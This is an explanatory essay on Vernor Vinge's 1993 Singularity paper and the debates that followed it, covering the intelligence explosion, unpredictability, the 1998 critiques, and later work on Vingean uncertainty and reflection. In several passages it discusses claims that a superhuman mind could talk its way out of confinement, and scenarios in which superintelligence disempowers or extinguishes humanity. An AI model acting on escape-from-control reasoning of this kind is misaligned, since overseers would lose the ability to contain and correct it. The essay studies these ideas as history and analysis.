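# Vernor Vinge's 1993 Singularity essay: unpredictable outcomes, doubts about confinement, and how the warnings were received

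## What did Vinge's 1993 essay say, and to whom?

Vernor Vinge used the phrase "technological singularity" to mean the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones and the break in history that would follow. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and won several Hugo Awards for his science fiction. His fullest statement of the idea, the short conference paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended." He counted human extinction among the possible results, and he thought that neither laws nor confinement would control such minds.

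### The symposium and the magazine

Vinge's first audience was mostly people who worked on space technology. He presented the paper at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by the NASA Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), it met at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, and a volunteer group at Lewis organised it to discuss technologies that did not yet exist. The catalogue entry, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), gives the purpose as interdisciplinary thinking about space exploration over the next thousand years. Vinge told this audience that the human era would end in about thirty years.

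The other keynote speakers were the roboticist Hans Moravec, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality. In the panel discussion that NASA printed, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked what purpose computers smarter than people would have. Moravec answered that they would compete against each other. Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said "competing against us", and Moravec agreed that "we are out of the game." He pictured fully automated companies whose taxes would support a retired human race. Stoker asked whether this was where they wanted to go. Krueger replied that there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go". Vinge had a similar reason for thinking that nobody would stop.

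Nobody on the panel discussed the matter much further. The notes from a smaller session with Vinge on the first day cover computers for sculptors and unequal access to the Internet, but not extinction or control.

Vinge had been working on the idea for more than a decade before the 1993 essay. In a 2001 interview he said that he first used the term "Singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put it into print in a column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* gives as its earliest citation for *Singularity*. In the column, he likened the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into, and complained that it already kept writers from extrapolating honestly to an interstellar future. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

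Vinge's fiction reached more people. "True Names" (1981) is a novella about hackers in a shared virtual world. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few travellers who have skipped forward in time find the Earth empty and disagree about whether humanity died or turned into something else. *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which won a Hugo in 1993, has superintelligences called Powers. Vinge keeps them out of most of the galaxy by making high intelligence physically impossible there.

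The essay reached a second audience, the readers of *Whole Earth Review*, because of Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, wrote that the novel's vision of the singularity had "haunted" him. While guest-editing an issue of the *Review*, he asked Vinge for a piece on the subject, and Vinge sent a revision of the paper he had just given in Ohio. In his introduction to the piece, Brand remarked that he knew of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction.

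The revision, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), appeared in the magazine's Winter 1993 issue. Vinge called it "slightly changed", and the argument is the same, but some of the cuts matter for tracing the warnings. He removed the abstract, including the line about the end of the human era. He also dropped his remark that the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, whose hopes for confinement he was attacking, agreed that superhuman minds threatened the human status quo. He cut a passage on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to a sentence or two. *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted the magazine text in 2013 with comments by Vinge dated 2003.

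### What the Singularity is, and when

In Vinge's definition of the Singularity, "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence" forces people to throw away their existing models of the world, because "a new reality rules". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because it goes to infinity, but Vinge's sense doesn't require anything to become infinite.

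A claim about speed links the cause to the effect. Vinge wrote that animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because their trials have to happen in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would be to humans roughly what humans are to animals. They could also make even more intelligent minds, on a shorter timescale each time. Vinge offered little argument for that last step, writing that there "seems no reason" why it should not happen.

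Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users could fairly be called superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

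Vinge took the number of routes to the Singularity as a further reason for confidence that it would happen. In notes for a later talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he called the range of projects one of the strongest arguments for expecting it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because several routes make an outcome more likely only to the extent that they can fail separately, and Vinge said that all but the biological one depended on better computer hardware. In his 2003 comments, in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the biological route depended on it indirectly. A long stall in hardware would therefore have set back all four routes at once.

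Hardware was also the basis of the forecast. A friend, Charles Platt, had teased Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid setting a deadline that kept moving, Vinge named dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He didn't give a most likely year or a probability. The range ends seven years later than the thirty-year forecast in the paper's abstract, which ran to 2023.

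He cited in support a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion and the Singularity might never come. Vinge's window almost matches the majority's. But he expected software development to be slow and full of false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was well past the brain's power.

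Vinge still thought the dates "reasonable" in 2003, and in 2010 he told a conference of AI practitioners that the Singularity remained "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" on the same schedule. By saying "non-catastrophic", he allowed that a war or some other disaster could stop progress first, an exception missing from the 1993 sentence.

As of December 2026, Vinge's window has four years left. Its early edge passed without a Singularity, as his wording allowed. Machines now outdo people at much intellectual work, but Vinge's standard was creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no public system clearly meets it. Such creatures could still arrive by 2030, though informed people disagree about whether they will. Vinge's 2003 comments have held up rather well. He worried that programmers might never manage the complexity of the software, and advised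 readers to watch large software projects and the use of biological models on massively parallel machines. The second was the one to watch, because today's leading systems are artificial neural networks that learn on such machines.

### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge did not claim to be the first to describe a singularity. In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever-accelerating technology and its approach to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought, however, that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

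He owed more to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) made the argument that later writers call the intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

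The first step of the argument holds by definition, since a machine that is better than every human at everything is better than human engineers at engineering. The explosion also depends on how quickly each generation can design the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation takes half as long to design its successor as the one before it took. Then any number of generations fit into twice the time of the first, and the runaway is abrupt until some physical limit stops it. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the last, and the extra intelligence does not make up for the difficulty, progress continues slowly. Neither Good's definition nor Vinge's paper establishes which case is real.

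Vinge objected to Good's proviso that the machine be docile. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not followed up "its most disturbing consequences". Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The criticism seems fair. Good did see that everything depended on the machine's docility, but he put the point in a subordinate clause, and his abstract begins with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Most of the rest of the abstract describes a theory of how the brain works, and Good guesses there that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

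Good eventually came very close to Vinge's position. In a late statement, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Existential risk from AI*, he suspected that the word "survival" should read "extinction", and he blamed international competition.

### Faster minds and better minds

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by how much it could do and left open what kind of mind it would have. Vinge distinguished between kinds of superhuman mind, and much of his essay depends on that distinction. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind equivalent to a human one but much faster. In his example, the mind runs a million times faster than its keepers, so a year of its thought takes about thirty-two seconds of their time. Vinge guessed that such a mind would "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", or tens of thousands of years of its own time. He thought even this weaker kind could talk its way out of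 any confinement.

*Strong superhumanity* means a mind that is better in kind than a human one. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what this would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running enormously fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no. He added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before being sped up, so he thought the mind's organisation was decisive and speed multiplied its effect. In his view, most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak form, but the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong form.

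Moravec took the other side at the symposium. He told the panel that if machines are like us but faster, they are smarter, because a person with enough paper and sharp pencils can handle almost any problem and lacks only the time. Landis objected that people admire Einstein for discovering relativity and would still admire him if it had taken him fifty years. Krueger answered that Einstein "came up with it faster than anybody else."

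Moravec's claim is consistent with the dog comparison, because he was speaking of machines *like us*, and a dog gets nowhere even with unlimited paper. Human minds may have crossed a threshold above which time and memory are all that anyone needs, or there may be further thresholds that humans cannot see, just as dogs cannot see ours. Vinge assumed that there are further thresholds, which the dog comparison makes imaginable but cannot show to exist.

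### The extropians

The extropians were among those who went on to argue about these ideas at length, most of whom were neither aerospace engineers nor AI researchers. As transhumanists, they wanted people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. They gathered around the philosopher Max More in the late 1980s and were notably optimistic about technology and free markets. More later co-edited *The Transhumanist Reader*, which includes Vinge's essay and its comments from 2003.

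Much of the movement's discussion took place on an email list. Any subscriber could write to all the others by sending a message to a single address, and they could reply to everyone the same way. Arguments could start within minutes and run for weeks, and no editor or referee screened the messages. Members called superintelligences "Powers", a word they borrowed from *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

The economist Robin Hanson tried to organize a more orderly discussion within this milieu. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that the usual conversations ranged too widely to examine any one topic critically. He therefore invited thirty-four people to comment on Vinge's concept, including the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin and the young philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. The discussion then moved to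 the extropians' list, where anyone could join in from 6 to 20 September 1998.

### The order of the argument

Each step of Vinge's argument depends on the one before, so a reader who rejects one need not accept the next. He first asked whether the Singularity can be avoided. He conceded that it might never happen if brains are vastly more powerful than computers, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right. But he argued that if it can happen, it will, because anyone who holds back lets a rival get there first. He then considered whether people could confine a superhuman mind and use only the results they had checked, and called this "intrinsically impractical". That led him to ask how bad the outcome might be. He answered "pretty bad", with extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening.

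Vinge then wrote that people cannot prevent the Singularity, but that they are the ones who will set it off and they have some freedom over how it starts. He therefore considered another route to it, intelligence amplification, which means raising human intellect through computers, networks and biology. He had hoped to find clearly safer approaches there, but reported that he had not. In the last part of the essay, he supposes that everything goes as well as anyone could wish, and asks whether the people who got their wish would still be recognisably themselves.

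## Why did Vinge think the future after superintelligence could not be predicted?

Vinge's claim that people cannot foresee the world after the Singularity grew out of a problem in writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee made more intelligent by scientists, and the obvious sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. When he tried to write something like it, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in a collection of his stories, and *Vingean uncertainty* reprints it in Arbital, an online encyclopedia on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want).

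Campbell's ruling applies mainly to strong superhumanity, and much less to the weak kind, which is only faster. An author can write a character who thinks faster than the author does, for example by spending a week working out a deduction that a detective makes in a second. But extra time doesn't help with thoughts the author could never have.

In the 1993 essay, Vinge extended the writers' difficulty to everybody. He wrote that writers who tried to say specifically what technology would do "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set fantasies about such technology millions of years ahead. Now they could not see even as far as an interplanetary empire, because superhuman minds would probably arrive first.

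### The argument and how strongly Vinge put it

Vinge never set out his argument as a list of premises, but it is roughly that people forecast a society's course by modelling those who act in it, and they base all these models on how fast humans learn, what humans want and what humans can invent. After the Singularity, superhuman minds would drive progress, and people would understand those minds about as well as animals understand people. Their models would therefore be wrong about the actors who mattered most.

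Vinge knew that his argument relied mainly on the comparison with animals. When he considered what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, or a day or two, he wrote, "I have only analogies to point to". His premise about models is also weaker than it looks, because some forecasts don't depend on how intelligent anyone is. For example, predicting that superhuman minds will not send signals faster than light requires no theory of those minds.

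Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable could mean that no useful prediction about the world after superintelligence is possible, or only that prediction gets harder, which takes less to prove. The essay is mostly compatible with the weaker reading. Vinge wrote that people would have to discard their models, which leaves room for better ones, and that the event "may still be a great surprise and a greater unknown." In the story collection he had called a singularity a place where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", although he added that the world would then pass beyond human understanding.

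The phrase critics usually quote for the strong form of this claim comes from *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's (1995) interview with Vinge for *Wired*. Asked what a cultural singularity meant to him, Vinge answered that it is called that because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." He tended to make stronger claims in conversation than on paper. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the later world was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity", and the magazine *Reason* quoted him as saying that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm."

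In the essay, Vinge wrote as if some things about the post-Singularity world could be known, contrary to the strong form of the claim. He predicted that this world "will involve extremely high-bandwidth networking", and that strongly superhuman minds would be able to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also wrote that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions, though, as with starting an avalanche, it might not be clear which nudge is the right one. This implies some knowledge of what would follow, since a person who could know nothing about it would have no basis for choosing a nudge.

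### The objections of 1998

The critics in Robin Hanson's online symposium mostly attacked the strong form of Vinge's claim. Hanson quoted the essay's wall metaphor and the interview's phrase "completely unknowable" in a single sentence, and the physicist Michael Nielsen opened his comment with the passage from *Wired*.

Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people combined in the word "singularity": that progress would become extremely steep, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the world afterwards would be unpredictable. He thought that making unpredictability part of the definition tended to "create a mental block". His main objection was that if the later world is unknowable, and not just unknown now, nobody can anticipate how present actions would affect it, so there is no reason to try to make the singularity go well. This doesn't refute the claim, which might be true even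 if it leaves people with no reason to act. But it is a serious problem for Vinge, who wanted people to try to guide events.

Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation through space, moving in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economic reasoning to explain some of what they did. He put most weight on values. A superintelligence would get its values from the people who built it, and it would have great power to make the world fit them. One could therefore try to predict the outcome by asking what the most influential people would value at the time. Each plausible set of values would have its own end state, and once events were heading towards one, they would continue towards it. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis".

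To illustrate this, he wrote that there is "nothing implausible" about a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it is hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He meant that intelligence does not push a mind towards purposes that humans would find worthy, a claim he later developed and named the orthogonality thesis. If this is right, a superintelligence will not abandon its original goal for something nobody expected, so its goal is a good guide to the future.

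The example also shows the weak point in Bostrom's case. He allowed that a superintelligence could get unintended values by accident, but said that this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made." If such mistakes are likely, the makers' values are a poor guide to the outcome, and an observer would have to predict which mistake they will make. The track hypothesis makes the future predictable only to people who can reliably put chosen values into a machine, or who at least know which values went in. Bostrom also accepted a weaker kind of unknowability, in which someone might know that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure but be unable to calculate what arrangement of matter would do it, or to imagine how the resulting experiences would feel.

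Hanson objected to the comparison with animals. By the time of the symposium, people were saying that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish, though Vinge's essay does not mention goldfish. Hanson replied that this treats minds as points on a single line, where each creature is unable to understand any creature far enough above it. On his account, goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have language and general reasoning, and the sciences of mind and computation draw a sharp distinction between such general systems and far more limited ones. He had made the point more bluntly that July in *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998), a message to the extropians' list, where he wrote that the image of a superintelligence as incomprehensible as humans are to ants "suggests a terrible failing of our sciences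 of mind".

Damien Sullivan, another contributor, used computer science to make a version of the argument. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. Sullivan thought humans are universal in this sense. A superintelligence would then differ from a person the way a computer with sixteen megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes, not the way a computer differs from a wristwatch.

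Hanson and Sullivan make a good case that humans could understand a great deal about superhuman minds if somebody explained it to them, but predicting what those minds will do is different. A student can follow a proof that the student could never have found, but only after someone has found it. Sullivan conceded that some ideas could be too big for a human mind to hold. A small computer without extra storage likewise fails on a large program, even if it is universal in theory. Hanson answered that groups of people already understand and manage things that no single member could. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual," rather than stopping at a sharp wall.

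Hal Finney, a programmer on the extropians' list, accepted the comparison with lower animals but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued that insects have no understanding in the human sense but do have a built-in model of the world, which lets a butterfly find flowers and avoid large animals. The model doesn't include cities or music, but it covers the part of human behaviour that matters to the butterfly, that a large moving thing may be dangerous. With similar models, lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches do very well around people. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict a few simple things about superintelligences without coming close to understanding them.

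This reading of the analogy is clever but not very reassuring. Finney's examples are species that prospered, but the species that human activity wiped out had built-in models too. A butterfly's instincts help it escape a hand or a net, but not insecticide or a ploughed meadow. Insects also got their models through natural selection, which killed vast numbers of those with worse models, and humans meeting a superintelligence might not get so many attempts.

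Nielsen argued that very few predictions are certain, and that calling an event predictable usually means only that its possible outcomes are not all equally probable. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but there were good grounds for thinking it very likely. By this standard, the strong claim implies that people should treat every possible future after superintelligence as equally likely, which Nielsen found ridiculous.

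He pointed out that people can at least rule out some futures, because superintelligences would have to obey physics and mathematics. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a good reason to think that nobody can. In 1982, physicists proved from facts known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Theorists have also proved that a problem called Succinct Circuit Value has no efficient solution on an ordinary or quantum computer, so a superintelligence using such machines could not solve even modest instances of it. People can learn about the limits of future technology from such results without knowing what the technology will be.

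The research group AI Impacts later gave a similar example using pinball. It calculated that the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million. That is enough to turn an error the width of an atom into one the width of a disk, so no intelligence could predict the ball's path much further.

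Nielsen admitted that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and when he asked whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, he answered, "I'm not sure." People who worry about superintelligence mostly want to know whether they will survive and who will be in charge, and the laws of physics allow almost any answer to those questions.

### What Vinge gave up, and what he kept

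In his replies, Vinge remarked that people usually told him nobody could make a human-equivalent machine, but that this group most often criticized his claim that the future after superintelligence was unknowable. He restated his position in a mild form, saying that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." He called this mild form "still very credible".

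Vinge stopped arguing for the strong form of his claim, though he wrote that his intuition still favoured it. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind at the human level could understand higher ones in a general way. He had also found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. In that picture, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's. It would make decisions based on what came up from an enormous and highly capable unconscious, and to a human observer the mind would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

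Vinge also conceded part of Nielsen's argument. He recalled once saying, or having a character say, that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He now agreed that Nielsen's examples showed that some clear goals are out of reach.

Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion. The transhumanist Anders Sandberg had complained of the same habit, comparing it to believers saying "It is the Will of God". Vinge did not rebuke them, but he said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that if the transition was slow it was "a matter of life and death that we do so." He had already speculated about them in a 1996 essay for a British science-fiction convention. He wrote there that the Post-Human era was "in a sense" beyond human knowing, since its major players would be like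 gods to us, and then described at some length what it might be like.

Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable applies to people who stay as they are. Mike Lorrey had argued on the extropians' list that the Singularity is a horizon, which retreats as people become more intelligent and see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might experience it that way. He still preferred the word "Singularity" because the change would probably be as great as the one from a chimpanzee to a human, and the person might not be the same one afterward. He wrote that a child may in some sense contain the embryo it grew from, but nobody would describe the embryo as having moved its horizon.

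Vinge's concession satisfied Hanson on this point. On 7 September 1998, Hanson wrote to the list that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally, "though he for some reason still likes to use that word", and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. He then turned to speed, where he thought the real disagreement lay. The milder claim is hard to object to partly because it is so weak. Vinge never explained how anyone could tell that one kind of progress was qualitatively less understandable than another, and a farmer of 1700 would have found the twentieth century hard to understand too. On 16 September, Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

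Vinge still thought in 2008 that the future after superintelligence could not be predicted. In an interview with David Orban that year, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and said that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The most useful later work on this question comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had taken part in the 1998 symposium as an enthusiast for the strong claim. A decade later he was writing about how to make AI safe, so he needed to know what people can justifiably believe about a mind smarter than their own, and he used chess to work this out.

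Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagined watching Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in history, play chess against an ordinary grandmaster he called Mr. G. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position he would guess the best move he could see, whichever of them was to play. His belief that Kasparov was better was still more than disguised ignorance, because it predicted that Kasparov would win, and that prediction could fail.

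His everyday example was a lift to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict which way the driver will go at any junction, but is confident that the car will reach the airport. Ordinary forecasting, by contrast, works forward from the present one step at a time.

A reader commented below the post that this is unremarkable because it is true of every control system. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for months, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people come in. The reader was right, but the prediction works only if the forecaster knows the setting and the heater is powerful enough for the room.

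Half of Vinge's claim holds in this account, because anyone who could always say which move a stronger player would make could play those moves and be just as strong. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) set out to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even when its goals are known. There are exceptions. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so a superhuman opponent could not surprise them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also notes that the limit applies to prediction without the help of machines, since anyone can run a second copy of a chess program and read off its moves.

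Arbital's article disagrees with Vinge about whether results can be predicted. It uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the way observers become less sure of an agent's next action, but more sure of where its actions will lead, as the agent becomes more capable. The article explicitly rejects the idea that people can't know anything about smarter beings.

It uses a thought experiment to show that this is more than a play on words. A human playing against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, writes down a probability for every legal move the machine might make at each turn. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player therefore has the same expectations about the next move from either opponent, but expects that Deep Blue will probably win the game and that RandomBlue will sooner or later make a terrible move.

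The player should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which machine makes it. Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, so if it makes one the player thought unlikely, it has probably seen something good that the player missed, and the player should expect to do worse than before. An unlikely move from RandomBlue should encourage the player, because it was drawn at random and is probably bad. As Yudkowsky wrote in *Expected Creative Surprises*, also from 2008, the more a superior opponent's move surprises him, "the more confident I become of this final outcome."

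The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on this kind of confidence. If *d* is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect half a point each. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A draw counts as half a point, so a score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws.

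The formula predicts results from the players' ratings alone, without predicting any moves. Suppose a spectator is good enough to guess the stronger player's next move one time in three, and each guess is independent. The chance of guessing all forty of that player's moves in a game would be about one in twelve billion billion. Yet if the ratings differed by 800 points, the same spectator could expect the stronger player to score 99 points in a hundred games.

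### Machines that build smarter machines

An AI that designs a smarter successor would face the same problem Vinge described for humans, because it cannot work out in advance what the successor will do. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, announced a paper on this problem by MIRI's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They named the subject Vingean reflection.

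The AI has to approve its successor's design without knowing every action the successor will take. It can rely only on general statements, such as "whatever the successor does, it will first have proved that the action is safe". Such a statement covers actions that nobody has thought of. Deep Blue's programmers similarly knew that it would try to win, though they didn't know which moves it would make.

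Fallenstein and Soares discuss an obstacle to doing this with formal proofs. The AI needs to get from "my successor has proved that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", and this is difficult even if both use the same system of logic. Löb's theorem, a result from the 1950s, says that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. The AI therefore cannot prove in general that its own kind of proof is trustworthy. It can vouch for a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation would have to be weaker than the last, the opposite of what self-improvement needs. The paper reviews partial workarounds but no complete solution. Vinge had treated the inability to predict a greater mind as a limit on human foresight, while Fallenstein and Soares treat it as a constraint on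 any safe design.

### What the chess example assumes

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that the outcome of the chess game was predictable because he understood Kasparov's goals. If a much stronger player didn't reveal whether they aimed to win, to lose, or to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern, an observer could infer from the 800-point advantage that the player would probably succeed, but not what the result would be. Whether people survive superintelligence likewise depends on its goal. Distinguishing moves from results doesn't identify that goal, so predicting the result requires a separate basis for identifying it, such as Bostrom's argument that the makers would pass on their own values, which has the weakness already described.

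Chess also limits what a player can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a modern chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can easily predict its behavior in the wider world, knowing that it won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence acting in the world has no such limit, and some of its options might rest on facts that nobody has discovered. This makes its moves harder to foresee than a chess program's. It may also make the result harder to foresee, because confidence in predicting the result of a chess game comes partly from knowing every way the game can end.

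Elo ratings summarise thousands of finished games, and there is no record of games between humanity and a superintelligence. A rating also reduces many skills to one number. The blogger apriiori (2025), in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, quotes a passage on this from Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. A character named Tessa concedes that the single line of Elo scores is imaginary. She says it stands in for many small differences in skill, which mostly favour the same player across the positions that two players are likely to reach. This is a fair defence of Elo, because all those positions are chess positions, but it is much less clear whether skills in engineering, persuasion, war and politics line up in the same way.

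*Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the Vietnam War as a case where intelligence did not bring success. President Kennedy brought in Robert McNamara as Secretary of Defense, and McNamara brought in a group of brilliant young analysts. They deliberated carefully at every step, and the outcome was catastrophic. This is good evidence that being cleverer by human standards does not decide a political struggle. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because McNamara's analysts were facing other humans and any gap in intelligence between the two sides was small.

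Defenders of the chess argument reply that some results may be predictable even when an agent's goals are unknown. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. People who found superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for, because almost any purpose requires energy. Observers may therefore be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals.

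Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of reasoning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider the date and the course of events hard to predict, but the ending easy. They argue that training would give a superintelligence strange preferences that nobody chose, and that very few such preferences would be best satisfied by a world with people still in it. They do not claim to know what those preferences would be. If they are right, the outcome is predictable in the same way that a far stronger chess player's victory is. Chess offers no evidence that a superintelligence's preferences would conflict with ours, however, because the rules of the game give the players opposite goals.

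## How bad, and how good, did Vinge think the outcome could be?

Vinge never worked out what a superintelligence would want. He reasoned instead from how people treat animals, and concluded that the Post-Human era could be "pretty bad". In the 1993 essay, he gave the physical extinction of the human race one short sentence, as "one possibility". He then cited Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments with such powerful machines might decide they no longer needed citizens. In that scenario, nobody has to hate the citizens for them to lose their protection, because their work and taxes no longer matter.

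### Minds as components

Vinge thought that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility". He found some of the cruder physical abuses of animals implausible as a model for the future, and worried more about work. He thought a world run by superhuman minds would still have plenty of jobs that call for roughly human intelligence, such as controlling an autonomous device or running a low-level function inside a larger mind. He drew on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, whose book *The Society of Mind* describes a mind as a large collection of simpler agents. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to be such a collection, with some very competent agents.

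Some of these members might only process digital signals and would be "more like whales than humans". Others might closely resemble people, but with a dedication to one task "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". None of them need be flesh and blood, but they might still be the closest thing to humans left.

In the comparison with animals, cattle show that a lineage can die out in the wild while flourishing in human service. The aurochs, the wild ox of Europe and Asia, went extinct in the seventeenth century, but more than a billion of its domesticated descendants are alive today, bred for meat, milk and hauling.

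Vinge didn't explain why a superhuman mind would want *self-aware* parts. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any clerk and has no inner life, and a superhuman designer could presumably build most components that way. His worst case requires that awareness either be useful for some jobs or unavoidably accompany the intelligence they need. He assumed this, and it may be true. He kept the idea for years. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed the treatment of animals under "Nightmare analogies" and thought that minds of roughly human level would very probably still have many "unpleasant jobs" to do. He referred his audience to his novella "The Cookie Monster", in which office workers discover that they are simulations.

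### The best case

Vinge then supposed that people could have the Singularity exactly as they wanted it. Humans would become their own successors, and the memory of their origins would temper whatever injustice occurred. People who chose to remain unchanged would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Progress would continue, and people could live as long as they could keep the universe going. The word "appearance" is a little chilling, because it means that ordinary people would not really be in charge even in the most generous future Vinge could imagine.

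Even the lucky ones would have a problem, because a mind that stays the same size would, Vinge wrote, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely it has to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the soul it started as. The repetition is the weaker worry, since someone who forgets the earlier rounds might not mind repeating them, but the loss of fellow-feeling is hard to avoid. Vinge's answer was that the later being would be everything the original was and vastly more, in the way that new life grows gradually out of old. Replying to his critics in 1998, he said that he could imagine living a thousand years or even ten thousand, but that to live a million he would have to become something much greater, which he did not object to.

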